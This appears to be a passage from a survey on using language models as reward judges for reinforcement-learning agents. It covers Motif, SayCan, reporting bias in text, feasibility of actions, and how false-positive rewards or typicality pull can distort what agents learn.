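Motif's usual prompt includes a one-sentence hint about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs, which Klissarov and colleagues reused in their 2024 comparison. In one Motif experiment, they removed the hint and trained agents on the resulting reward alone. The agents played markedly worse than with the hint but still played well, so Llama 2 evidently supplied a reasonable idea of good play by itself.

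They also replaced the hint with other preferences and compared each agent with one trained without a hint. A prompt favouring gold led to 106% more gold (95% confidence interval 64% to 157%), one favouring going down led to 17% more descents (9% to 26%), and one favouring combat led to 150% more kills (140% to 161%). All three preferences changed the trained agent's behaviour as the user asked, though the effect on descents was much smaller.

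The prompt and the prior combine in the reward models behind these agents. The prompts for gold and for descending both raised the ranking of messages related to doors, which neither prompt mentioned. Klissarov and colleagues again interpret this as anticipation, because there may be gold or stairs on the other side. The combat prompt raised the ranking of "Really attack the little dog?", so a general instruction to fight weakened the default preference for leaving pets alone.

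### Common sense, counting or game knowledge

Motif's success has several possible sources, and ablations that removed one part of the method at a time rule some of them out. The count correction is clearly necessary. The language model favoured armour and weapons, which are sensible things for a human player to seek, but this version of the game gave the agent no action for using them. Without the correction, the agent kept seeking them out and got stuck in endless loops.

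Counting alone doesn't seem to be enough. Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same score of 1, which removes the language model's judgment and, if they kept the count correction, leaves only a reward for seeing varied messages. That agent was not competitive with Motif, so Llama 2's ranking of the messages contributed something beyond message variety.

The training data might also have helped, since the screens came from agents that were already learning to maximise the score. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed this source of help in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. In their system, ONI, a language model labels messages from the agent's own play while the agent is learning. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, ONI can label about 810,000 messages in a run of 2 billion steps. In the simplest version, the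 model labels each message as helpful or unhelpful, and ONI stores the labels without fitting a reward model. Zheng and colleagues report that ONI matches Motif on a range of NetHack tasks with rare rewards, so screens from score-trained agents are not essential.

Knowledge of NetHack itself is much harder to rule out. The game dates from 1987, and players have written a lot about it. When asked about the game, Llama 2 described its goal, its monsters and the Amulet of Yendor that players try to retrieve. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older Google model, described it as a first-person shooter. Klissarov and colleagues treated this as a reason to choose Llama 2, but they did not report an agent trained on FLAN-T5's labels. Their prompt without hints, which they call "zero-knowledge", still names NetHack and asks the model to use what it knows about the game. The model can therefore still draw on any advice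 it absorbed from players, even without the researchers' advice. Larger versions of Llama 2 produced more successful agents, but a larger model probably has both more common sense and more knowledge of NetHack.

ELLM gives somewhat better evidence for general common sense. Its main Crafter prompt mentions only "a game", and Codex's failure to suggest making a wooden pickaxe, one of the first steps in a Minecraft guide, suggests that it wasn't following one. There are no strategy guides for Housekeep's rooms, although the training text no doubt contains plenty about where people keep things like lamps and mustard.

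Later methods extend these results without separating the two kinds of knowledge. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 3.1 to train five skills, such as exploring a level or trading with shopkeepers, and had a language model write code that combines them. Without further training, the combined agent beat agents trained specifically for the test tasks. But the researchers chose and described the skills using their own knowledge of the game. They also found that messages alone, which had been enough for a general sense of progress, gave the model too little context to judge a particular skill, so they added the dungeon level, the experience level and a record of what had changed over the last 100 steps.

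*SENSEI* (2025) replaces text with images. A vision-language model compares pictures by how interesting they are. The agent earns a reward for reaching interesting situations, and then for exploring from there where its predictions are uncertain. In two environments, the agent collected more reward than Plan2Explore, a leading exploration method that does not use a vision-language model. This supports the idea that human-like judgments of interest help exploration in newer systems too, but the comparison can't show whether those judgments came from general common sense or from familiarity with similar scenes.

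The masking method of Dubey and colleagues could help to separate common sense from game lore in NetHack. An experimenter could leave the game unchanged, remove its name from the prompt, and rewrite "You kill the grid bug!" as "You kill the insect!". Much of the game lore would then be useless to the model, but it could still use common sense about doors, stairs and gold. A second version could replace every noun with an invented word, as plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects in the browser game. If agents trained on the first version played about as well as Motif and agents trained on the second played much worse, general common sense would be the better explanation for Motif's success.

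## What people write about and what they leave out

ELLM and Motif get their common sense from written text, but people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 0.7 million. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) named this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. If it carries over into a language-model reward, an agent may seek striking events and neglect routine ones.

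### Crashes, races and late arrivals

The same web text contains "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". It contains "won the race" six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Gordon and Van Durme also compared mentions of crashes with American accident figures for 2006, and the last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Vehicle | Miles travelled per crash | Crashes | Mentions of crashes | Mentions per crash |
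|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The figures in the last column are rough because the web pages also discuss crashes from other years and countries. But the difference between cars and planes is far too large for that to explain.

One reason for the bias is that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity. People mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. They also write about what interests or matters to them, so a report on a forest fire covers the burnt homes before the dead chipmunks. Even rare things rarely get reported if they don't matter, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep.

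Routine facts still get into text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. A program that counts phrases will miss these facts, but a model that learns from whole sentences might pick them up.

### The colour of a banana

Colour is a convenient test because researchers can ask people what colour things are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with phrase counts and the answers of small language models.

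In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". The books give a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as cars. The most frequently mentioned colour was right for only 43.9% of the single-colour objects. The best versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two language models from 2019, did no better, at 40.4% and 42.9%. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shape, material and size. It found that models trained on images as well as text did better but kept some of the bias, and that larger models did no better than smaller ones.

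All of these models were small. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the colour test on models with up to 540 billion parameters. They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", changing the object each time, and compared the probabilities of the 11 colours as the next word. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model got 82.3% of the single-colour objects right and Google's largest PaLM model got 80.8%. From the smallest PaLM to the largest, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with phrase counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60. The largest models had therefore learned more than which words appear next to each other, though Liu and colleagues note that they may have memorised longer passages that state the usual colour.

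Across all 521 objects, the largest PaLM scored 64.9% when the prompt included the five examples and 42.6% when it included none, so a model can give a wrong answer to a question it would get right with a different prompt.

### What more data doesn't fix

Newer work is less encouraging. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), which covers Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, reports that colour errors become more likely when the training text pairs an object with one colour much more often than another. The odds of an error rise roughly six- to ninefold for each standard deviation of this frequency gap. These errors occur in explanations that a model generates from its own internal representations, so they may not appear when someone simply asks about a colour. The frequency gap also predicted individual errors only weakly.

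The clearest recent test concerns models that handle images. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that people who caption photographs leave out where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what came before or will come after. The researchers checked this in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned web images, then tested models on each kind of information. OpenCLIP models, trained on LAION, turn an image and a caption into embeddings and measure how well the two match.

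| Information | Share of LAION captions that contain it | OpenCLIP models | OpenAI's o1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.1% | 26–31% | 97.6% | 25% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43–64% | 88.2% | 11.1% |
| Absence | 0.1% | 12–13% | 64.7% | 25% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 97.0% | 50% |

People get all of these questions right. Kamath and colleagues fitted trends to 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size and training data. More computing power didn't improve accuracy on questions about position or about before and after, and barely improved it on questions about absence. It helped with counting, but matching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help.

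This is consistent with the colour results. A model can learn "black" from shoes and apply it to a horse, but "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so it needs examples of each. Some models also do much better, as o1's scores show. OpenAI doesn't publish o1's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether size, better data or reasoning before answering made the difference. The newest models compared are from 2024, and current ones may have closed more of the gap.

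The scores for absence matter most for a reward. OpenCLIP models do worse than guessing on these because they tend to ignore the word "not". If a designer rewards a robot for similarity to "a vase that is not broken", a picture of a broken vase may well score higher than one of an intact vase.

### Likelihood and judgment

How much of the bias reaches an agent should depend on how the designer derives a reward from the model. *Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) stresses that training fits these models to the distribution of human-written text. A reward equal to the log-probability of a caption should therefore inherit text frequencies directly.

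A delivery robot's captions might read "the robot was late" or "the robot was on time". If a model reproduced the web counts exactly, the reward for the late caption would be higher by ln(368,922/23,997), or about 2.7. A real model's probabilities also depend on the other words in the caption and the prompt, so the gap would differ, but nothing in the method favours punctuality.

Stating the goal in the prompt helps only if it shifts the probabilities enough. Suppose the prompt includes "the parcel must arrive by noon", which makes "on time" ten times as likely and "late" twice as likely. The late caption still wins, by 2.7 − ln(5), or about 1.1. Subtracting the caption's ordinary log-probability solves the problem:

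r(c) = ln P(c | goal) − ln P(c)

The punctual caption now gets a reward of ln(10), or 2.3, and the late one gets ln(2), or 0.7. By Bayes' rule, this reward equals ln P(goal | c) − ln P(goal). The last term is the same for every caption, so the reward ranks captions by how probable they make the goal, however common their wording.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) offers some support for the idea that comparing sentences removes the effect of word frequency. The benchmark pairs grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones. Rare words made the sentences much less probable, but Llama 3.1 70B still preferred the grammatical one in 74.5% of pairs with the rarest words, compared with 75.9% with common words. Both sentences in a pair contain much the same words, so most of the frequency effect cancels. It need not cancel between captions of two different events, because those captions can use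 different words.

Designers already use likelihood rewards, at least with video. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes VIPER, which rewards agents in Atari games and simulated robot tasks when a video prediction model assigns their behaviour high probability. That reward depends on what is common in the videos the model learned from, which may differ from what is common in text.

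When a designer instead asks the model to judge which of two captions better serves the goal, the model assigns a probability to an answer such as "the first", not to the captions themselves, so a caption that says "on time" can win even if the phrase is rare. A model that reasons before it answers can also use facts that people seldom state, such as that a parcel is more useful when it arrives on schedule.

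The fitted reward model could still reintroduce the effect of frequency. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared the scores that ten chatbot reward models gave to individual words with how common those words are in English. For a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common words, partly because positive words are common. After a correction for this, the effect remained in two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". The paper suggests that word frequencies influence the reward models through the language models they are built on. This evidence covers reward scores for single words, not for events in an agent's environment.

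### Fires and stoves

Reporting bias could make a robot earn more for a rescue than for the upkeep that would have made it unnecessary. Suppose a household robot can check every evening that the stove is off, which always prevents a fire. If it doesn't check, a small fire starts one night in ten, and the robot puts it out. A reward with reporting bias gives 5 for "the robot puts out a fire" and 0.2 for "the stove is off". Skipping the check then earns an average of 0.5 a night, against 0.2 for checking, so training favours the robot that lets fires start. The user would much rather have no fires, so this is a distortion. A penalty of more than 3 for the start of each fire would reverse the ranking, if a caption mentions the start.

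Likelihood undervalues upkeep, but a judge that reasons about consequences could overvalue it by exaggerating risks. According to Liu and colleagues, Shwartz and Choi found in 2020 that language models of the time overestimated rare events. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) gives reporting bias as one possible reason why models separate likely from unlikely events poorly. If a fire does damage worth 20, a stove check that prevents one fire in ten nights is worth 2. A judge that puts the risk at one night in two will value the check at 10, and the robot may keep checking the stove when it should be doing other work worth 5.

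A reward that ignores upkeep doesn't always lead an agent to neglect it. Motif's agent lived longer than the agent trained on the game score, although staying alive is mostly uneventful. An agent that survives can collect more rewards later, and reinforcement learning can credit those rewards to the uneventful steps before them. The prediction of neglect therefore applies mainly to upkeep that doesn't lead to later rewards for the agent, such as keeping a stove off.

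### Captions as a second filter

The captions that the language model judges leave out most of what the agent does. Motif's reward model receives only NetHack's messages, so it can't distinguish between the 80 to 90% of screens that have none. A turn spent resting to recover health and a turn spent pacing both produce an empty caption. When both captions in a pair are empty, Klissarov and colleagues record "no preference" without querying the language model.

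Motif's count correction then removes almost all reward for turns without a message, since a thousand screens with no message together receive little more than the first one. This bias comes from the game's designers rather than from Llama 2, so a better language model would not remove it. The designers presumably print messages for the same reason people speak, which is to tell someone something new.

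One remedy is to caption every step, including those where nothing changes, but a captioner has to be told to do this. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With a standard instruction, 2% of captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the instruction asked for these things, the shares rose to 52% and 44%. Asking only for longer captions didn't have this effect. Replacing the people with a language model doesn't either. The training data for LLaVA-1.5, an image model that learned partly from GPT-4's descriptions, also contained few mentions of absence or time. A designer who wants an agent to get credit for an uneventful night should therefore ask the captioner to report what hasn't changed, such as the stove still being off.

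### When the look of the scene changes the agent

Images avoid the problem of missing messages, but they have their own bias. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid with rewards from CLIP, the type of model that OpenCLIP reproduces. The reward was the similarity between a picture of the humanoid and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They then changed only how the scene looked.

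| Textures | Camera | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| More realistic | Original | 91% |
| More realistic | Fixed, angled down at the humanoid | 100% |

The body, the physics and the sentence were the same each time. A second experiment, in which a car has to climb a hill, gave a similar result. The agents failed to learn the task with the plain default graphics, but reached 100% success under most settings when textures made the scene look like a real car on a real mountain. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that realistic scenes work better because they are closer to the images CLIP learned from.

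These experiments provide evidence from trained agents, which most work on reporting bias lacks. But they vary how closely a scene resembles the training images rather than how often people report an event. Realistic textures might also have helped simply by making the limbs easier to distinguish. The success rates are somewhat uncertain too, because one researcher alone judged whether the humanoid was kneeling for at least half of each episode.

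Rocamonde and colleagues also tried a correction that resembles the subtraction for captions. They described the scene without the goal, as "a humanoid robot", and used the difference between this and the goal description to discount features of the picture unrelated to kneeling. The corrected reward agreed better with human labels, especially for smaller models. The reward's agreement with human labels also improved smoothly as CLIP grew, but agents trained with the three smaller models never learned to kneel, while those trained with the largest always did. A bias that grows gradually in a reward may therefore change behaviour suddenly or have no visible effect on it.

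### A test with routine and striking events

There appears to be no controlled test of whether reporting bias in a language-model reward changes what an agent learns. Such a test could use a simulated house with many pairs of behaviours, such as checking a stove and putting out a fire, where the user prefers the routine behaviour in every pair. The language model's training text should be public, so that the experimenter can count how much more often people write about the striking behaviour. The captions for the two behaviours in each pair should match in length and detail.

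The experimenter would then train agents on caption likelihood, on likelihood with the subtraction, and on preference labels. If reporting bias affects the rewards, agents should neglect the routine behaviour most in the pairs with the largest frequency gap, and those trained on likelihood without the subtraction should neglect it more than the others. Running each condition twice, once with captions only for events and once with a caption at every step, would separate the effect of the captions from that of the model.

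A correlation with text frequency could still have another cause, since striking events differ from routine ones in many ways. The experimenter could test the cause directly by training the same language model further on text that describes routine events more often. Kamath and colleagues did something similar for counting: they raised the share of counting examples in LLaVA's additional training data from 6.9% to 39%, and its counting score was 54.4% instead of 50.7%. If extra text about people checking their stoves led to a robot that checks the stove more often, the neglect would have come at least partly from what people leave out of their writing.

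## What sounds sensible and what the agent can do

Most written advice about housework assumes the reader has two hands and cleaning supplies. A language model that learned from such advice may favour an action that a particular robot cannot perform. Plausibility is how sensible an action sounds as text, and feasibility is whether a given agent can carry it out in its environment.

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) worked in an office kitchen with a one-armed mobile robot from Everyday Robots that has a two-fingered gripper. Suppose someone spills a drink there, and the kitchen has a sponge but no vacuum cleaner.

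| | Feasible | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Bring a sponge | Vacuum up the drink |
| Implausible | Push a sponge to the spill with a drink can | Order the drink back into its glass |

A language model can distinguish actions that sound sensible from those that don't using text alone, but whether the robot can carry them out depends on its gripper and on what is in the kitchen. Ahn and colleagues give "I can vacuum that up for you" as a typical answer from a model that has no information about the robot.

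### Impossible, unlikely and odd events

The probabilities a language model assigns to sentences contain a good deal of information about what can happen. *Event knowledge in large language models* tested five models from 2018 to 2023, none tuned as an assistant, on pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model got a pair right if it gave the more sensible sentence the higher probability.

| Sensible sentence | Less sensible sentence | Models correct | People correct |
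|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop | The laptop bought the teacher (impossible) | 93–98% | 100% |
| The nanny tutored the boy | The boy tutored the nanny (unlikely) | 74–84% | 95% |
| The actor won the award | The actor won the battle (unlikely) | 86–93% | 99% |

One proposed explanation for the gap is that a verb such as "buy" needs a living subject, and almost every use of the verb in the training text follows this rule, whereas no such rule excludes a boy tutoring a nanny. Reporting bias may also contribute, because people write about unlikely events fairly often but rarely about impossible ones. When both participants are people, the models may also confuse who did what to whom. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, didn't close the gap.

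A robot needs to distinguish actions it can carry out from actions it can't. "The robot vacuumed up the drink" is grammatical and describes an ordinary event, so a model can't use its ability to reject sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher" to detect that the kitchen has no vacuum cleaner.

The probabilities also depended heavily on the choice of words. When the researchers replaced the words in a sentence with near-synonyms, the models' scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people's ratings. A robot rewarded according to caption probability could therefore receive a different reward because the captioning program writes "grabbed" instead of "picked up".

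In the laptop sentences, the possible event is also the ordinary one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by making the possible event odd. One sentence is "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is strange but possible. The paired sentence replaces "explorer" with "brake", which is more closely related to cars but makes the event impossible. All of the base models tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, gave the impossible sentence the higher probability in at least half of such pairs. In a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy never rose above chance during training at any size.

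The test is narrow. It has 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs, and in every impossible sentence a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. If the pattern extends to tools, a likelihood reward might rank "the robot dried the glass with the tap" above "the robot dried the glass with a sock", although only the sock could dry it.

Models do better on less adversarial sentences. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases, such as "baking a cake inside" followed by "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) or "a sigh" (inconceivable). The probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models separated the four categories well. In a model they followed through training, the difference between improbable and impossible emerged last.

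Models may also hold more information about possibility than their sentence probabilities show. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied internal activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence. They paired sentences from two categories, such as improbable and impossible, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences across pairs. This average is a direction that can be used to classify new pairs. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability at telling the categories apart, even on pairs designed to mislead. Here too, the distinction between improbable and impossible events was the last one the models learned.

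A model that answers a question about two captions might use this internal information better than a reward based on caption probability does. But all of these results come from probabilities and activations for general sentences about the world. They include no trained agents, and none of the sentences depends on what a particular robot can reach.

### Recognising progress without knowing the controls

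A 2024 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues suggests that an agent can learn from a judge that knows little about the agent's actions. In three environments, they measured how closely a reward fitted to a language model's preference labels correlated with the value function of an agent in training. The correlation rose as the agent's policy improved, and it was higher than for the environment's own reward. The language model's preferences were therefore more like a good player's expectations than a beginner's.

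In a small grid world, an agent had to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. The fitted reward rose at the key and at the door, and an agent trained with it reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal.

Klissarov and colleagues then tested whether the language model could match actions to their effects. They gave it an observation and an action, and asked which of two observations came next. They also gave it two successive observations and asked which of two actions had led from one to the other. One option in each pair was real and the other was random, so guessing would give 50%. The model did relatively poorly on both tests. When it had to generate the next observation, it was right 65% of the time in web tasks, 28% in Wordle and 0% in NetHack, although predicting an entire NetHack screen is a hard test.

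They also let GPT-4o choose the actions directly. It matched the agents trained on preference labels in the web tasks but did worse elsewhere, even though weaker models, Llama 3 and PaliGemma, had produced the labels. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the trained agents had practised in each environment, while GPT-4o had only examples and instructions. But that practice probably made up for the labelling models' lack of knowledge about the controls.

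The value of an action shows why this is possible. Leaving out discounting and any immediate reward, it is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) · V(s')

where the sum runs over every state s' that might follow. P is the probability that action a leads from state s to s', and V is how promising s' is. Suppose the kitchen robot has to open a drawer, with a value of 1 for an open drawer and 0 for a closed one. Pulling the knob works 4 times in 10 because the gripper slips, while hooking a finger over the rim works 9 times in 10. A judge that only recognises open drawers is enough to train the robot, because practice will show that the knob earns 0.4 on average and the rim 0.9. A language model that chose the action itself would need some idea of those probabilities in advance.

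The judge does have to recognise the open drawer. In "sweep-into", a task where a simulated arm must sweep an object into a hole, agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues also measured PaliGemma's perplexity on captions of the task's images, which is lower when the model predicts the words better. It was 16, roughly equivalent to a choice among 16 equally likely options for each word. After they fine-tuned the model on about 100 images with captions written by GPT-4o, the agents' success rate rose substantially. The model's scores on general image-and-text tests fell only slightly, and one of them improved.

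The fine-tuning taught PaliGemma to describe images but included no examples of what a motor command does, so the original reward probably failed because the model couldn't interpret the scene correctly. The best preference-based rewards, including the fine-tuned one, gave an average performance of 89.9 across the four sets of tasks, compared with 86.3 for rewards designed by people.

A single observation may also not be enough to show progress. In NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the count correction with a prompt that told the model to avoid repetitive play. This worked when the model compared sequences of observations, but agents did poorly when the reward depended only on the current screen, which can't show whether an agent is going in circles.

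### SayCan: usefulness times the chance of success

Ahn and colleagues supplied the missing information about feasibility separately. Their system, SayCan, gives a language model the user's instruction and a fixed list of skills that the robot has already learned, such as "find a sponge". It then chooses a skill using this rule:

chance of progress ∝ P(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

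The first factor is the language model's probability for the skill's description. The second comes from a value function trained with a reward of 1 when the skill succeeds and 0 when it fails, so its value estimates the probability of success. The rule assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and that a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model gives.

Suppose a user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" when no sponge is in view. The numbers here are invented.

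| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

Going by the language model alone, the robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there, but the product is higher for finding one first. Once the robot is next to the sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.8, and that skill would have the highest product in the next round. SayCan repeats the process until "done" has the highest score. It never selects vacuuming up the drink, because vacuuming isn't on the list of skills.

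With PaLM as the language model, human raters accepted SayCan's plans for 84% of 101 instructions, compared with 67% without the success estimates. The estimates helped most on 11 instructions where the right plan depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, raising the number of good plans from 2 to 7. For instructions that spelled out the task in simple, structured language, success was 93% with or without the estimates.

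The robot completed 74% of the tasks, and sometimes failed even with a good plan. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success can also favour an easy skill over the right one. If wiping the table has a usefulness of 0.6 but succeeds only 10% of the time, it scores 0.06. Going to the trash can, with a usefulness of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, would score higher, at 0.095.

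SayCan multiplies a language model's score for each trained skill by the skill's estimated chance of success, then uses the product to choose between skills. Its results don't show what would happen if a designer used that product as a reward. Multiplying the reward by the chance of success could harm an agent that is still learning. If the agent succeeds at a new skill 2% of the time, a reward of 1 would shrink to 0.02, leaving little incentive to practise. It would be safer to use the estimate to decide which goals to suggest, reserve some practice for the unlikely ones, and give the full reward for any success.

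### Can the agent learn feasibility by trial?

If an agent can learn from practice what it can do, the reward doesn't need to include feasibility, as long as the judge scores finished outcomes and scores them correctly. A robot that can't vacuum never produces "the robot vacuumed up the drink", so it never gets a reward for it. ELLM's impossible suggestions never earned a reward for the same reason.

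*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* reports on agents trained only on a model's reward. The true reward, which the agents never received, rose along with the model's. There was a consistent gap between the two, but the true reward never started to fall during training while the model's kept rising.

Practice can waste time, however. If a language model suggests ten goals, four of them infeasible, and the robot tries each one 100 times, it makes 400 attempts at goals it can never reach. This may not matter much in a fast simulator, but at one minute per attempt, it takes a real robot almost seven hours.

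The harm can become permanent if the judge also rewards progress. Suppose the kitchen does have a vacuum cleaner, but one that can't handle liquids. The judge gives 0.5 for fetching it, which takes two steps, and 1 for a dry table, which takes ten steps with the sponge. With a discount factor of 0.9, fetching the vacuum cleaner is worth 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41, and drying the table is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the robot has time for only one of them, it will learn to fetch the useless vacuum cleaner, and further practice won't correct this because fetching it does earn more reward. Giving the 0.5 as a potential would avoid the problem, because the robot would lose it by the end of the episode.

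### When near-misses earn a reward

Trial and error also depends on the judge detecting failure. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) added errors to an otherwise correct reward and found that false positives (rewards for failed attempts) damaged learning much more than false negatives (missing rewards for successful attempts).

The reason is easiest to see early in training, when success is rare. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10 of its first 1,000 attempts. A judge that recognises 90% of successes but also accepts 10% of failures will reward 9 successes and 99 failures, so only 8% of its rewards go to real successes. A judge that misses half the successes but never accepts a failure gives just 5 rewards, all for real successes.

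*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found the same asymmetry with simulated errors modelled on those of vision-language models. Agents whose rewards included false positives did worse than an agent that received no reward for following instructions, which amounts to missing every success. The damage was severe when the simulated judge rewarded later steps before the agent had completed the earlier ones. The agent then got stuck repeating ineffective actions.

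Multimodal models still make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) describes examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data. In one, a robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The video ended with the monkey still in the air above the towel, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot successfully opened a drawer, but the model gave it 2 out of 5. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

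Success still earns the higher average reward when the judge's false positives are random, but a near-miss can become the best policy if the judge consistently rewards it. Suppose hovering over the towel and placing the toy both score 5, and a failed attempt at either scores 0. If the robot manages to hover 95% of the time but places the toy only 60% of the time, hovering earns 4.75 on average and placing earns 3, so the robot will learn to hover.

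*VLAW* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, to judge whether a robot has succeeded, and reports that the model's yes/no answers were too optimistic. To partly correct this, the method counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives in a check against 40 hand-labelled attempts.

In the example with 1,000 attempts, suppose a stricter threshold lowers the share of accepted failures from 10% to 1%, and the share of recognised successes from 90% to 60%. The judge would then reward 6 successes and about 10 failures, so the share of rewards that are deserved would rise from 8% to 38%. A stricter threshold won't help, though, if the model is confident that the hovering monkey is on the towel.

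It isn't clear how much of this optimism is an inherited prior. A toy held just above a towel looks much like the usual image of someone putting a toy down on one, so the model may be assuming the usual outcome. Or it may just be misjudging the distance between the two.

### When an odd method works

A judge can also undervalue an effective method because it looks strange. In the drawer example, pulling the knob works 40% of the time and hooking the rim works 90%. If the judge gives 1 for opening the drawer by the knob but only 0.4 for opening it by the rim, the knob earns 0.40 on average and the rim earns 0.36. These scores distort the reward if the user just wants the drawer open, because the robot will learn to pull the knob and will fail 60% of the time.

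The evidence that judges do this is indirect. In *RoboReward*, the low score for the opened drawer is a missed success, but the judge may simply have misread the video. Michaelov and colleagues show that base models can give odd but possible events too little probability, which matters more directly for likelihood rewards than for preference labels.

A designer can reduce the risk by showing the judge only the final state, so that both methods produce the same picture of an open drawer. The judge then can't penalise the robot for using the rim, but it may miss damage done while opening the drawer.

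## When the user wants something unusual

A language model that scores an agent can also misjudge the goal. Suppose a film crew is shooting a burglary scene and asks a robot to make a kitchen look ransacked. When people write about kitchens, they nearly always treat emptied drawers and overturned chairs as a problem, so the model may give a higher score to a neater kitchen than the crew wants. Typicality pull is the tendency of a model's judgment to drift toward usual behaviour when the stated goal is unusual.

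### Ambiguous, odd and reversed goals

Whether the drift is a mistake depends on what the user has said. "Get the kitchen ready" is ambiguous, but most people who say it want a clean kitchen, so a judge with no other information is right to favour a clean one.

"Keep the cutlery in the fridge" is an explicit but odd instruction. The reason is hard to guess, but almost no one who writes this wants the cutlery in a drawer, so a judge that rewards putting it there is wrong. Odd wording can also be a mistake, as with the sock and the casket, and a designer who suspects a mistake can ask the user before training begins.

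"Make the kitchen look ransacked" is just as explicit, but it reverses a familiar goal, so a judge's skill at the familiar task can make its labels less accurate. Suppose a judge can pick the tidier of two kitchens 95% of the time, but applies the reversal in only 40% of comparisons and otherwise answers as if the goal were to tidy up. It then labels 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 41%, of comparisons correctly. A poor judge that picks the tidier kitchen only 60% of the time and overlooks the reversal equally often labels 48% correctly. A reward model fitted to the good judge's labels would score the tidy kitchen about 0.36 higher than the ransacked one, compared with 0.08 higher for a model fitted to the poor judge's labels.

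### Negotiating to lose

In their GPT-3 experiments, Kwon and colleagues trained agents on unusual goals as well as ordinary ones. In their negotiation task, an agent called Alice and a partner called Bob divide up books, hats and balls. Each places a private value on every item and can get at most 10 points. People usually negotiate to do well for themselves, but the "push-over" goal requires Alice to end up with fewer points than Bob. The "competitive" goal requires her to get more.

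The prompt contained three sample negotiations instead of a definition of either style. Each sample came with a yes or no for whether Alice had shown the style and a short explanation. On average, the push-over agent finished 2.95 points behind Bob, and the competitive agent finished 2.92 points ahead. The push-over agent reached a deal every time, compared with 88% for the competitive one. These results show no sign of a bias toward winning. But this may be an easy reversal, since a judge that has inferred the rule only has to compare two scores.

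Across all four negotiating styles, GPT-3's labels were right 90% of the time. Agents trained on those labels showed the intended style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents trained on the true reward. A small network trained on the same three examples, without the explanations, gave correct labels only half the time.

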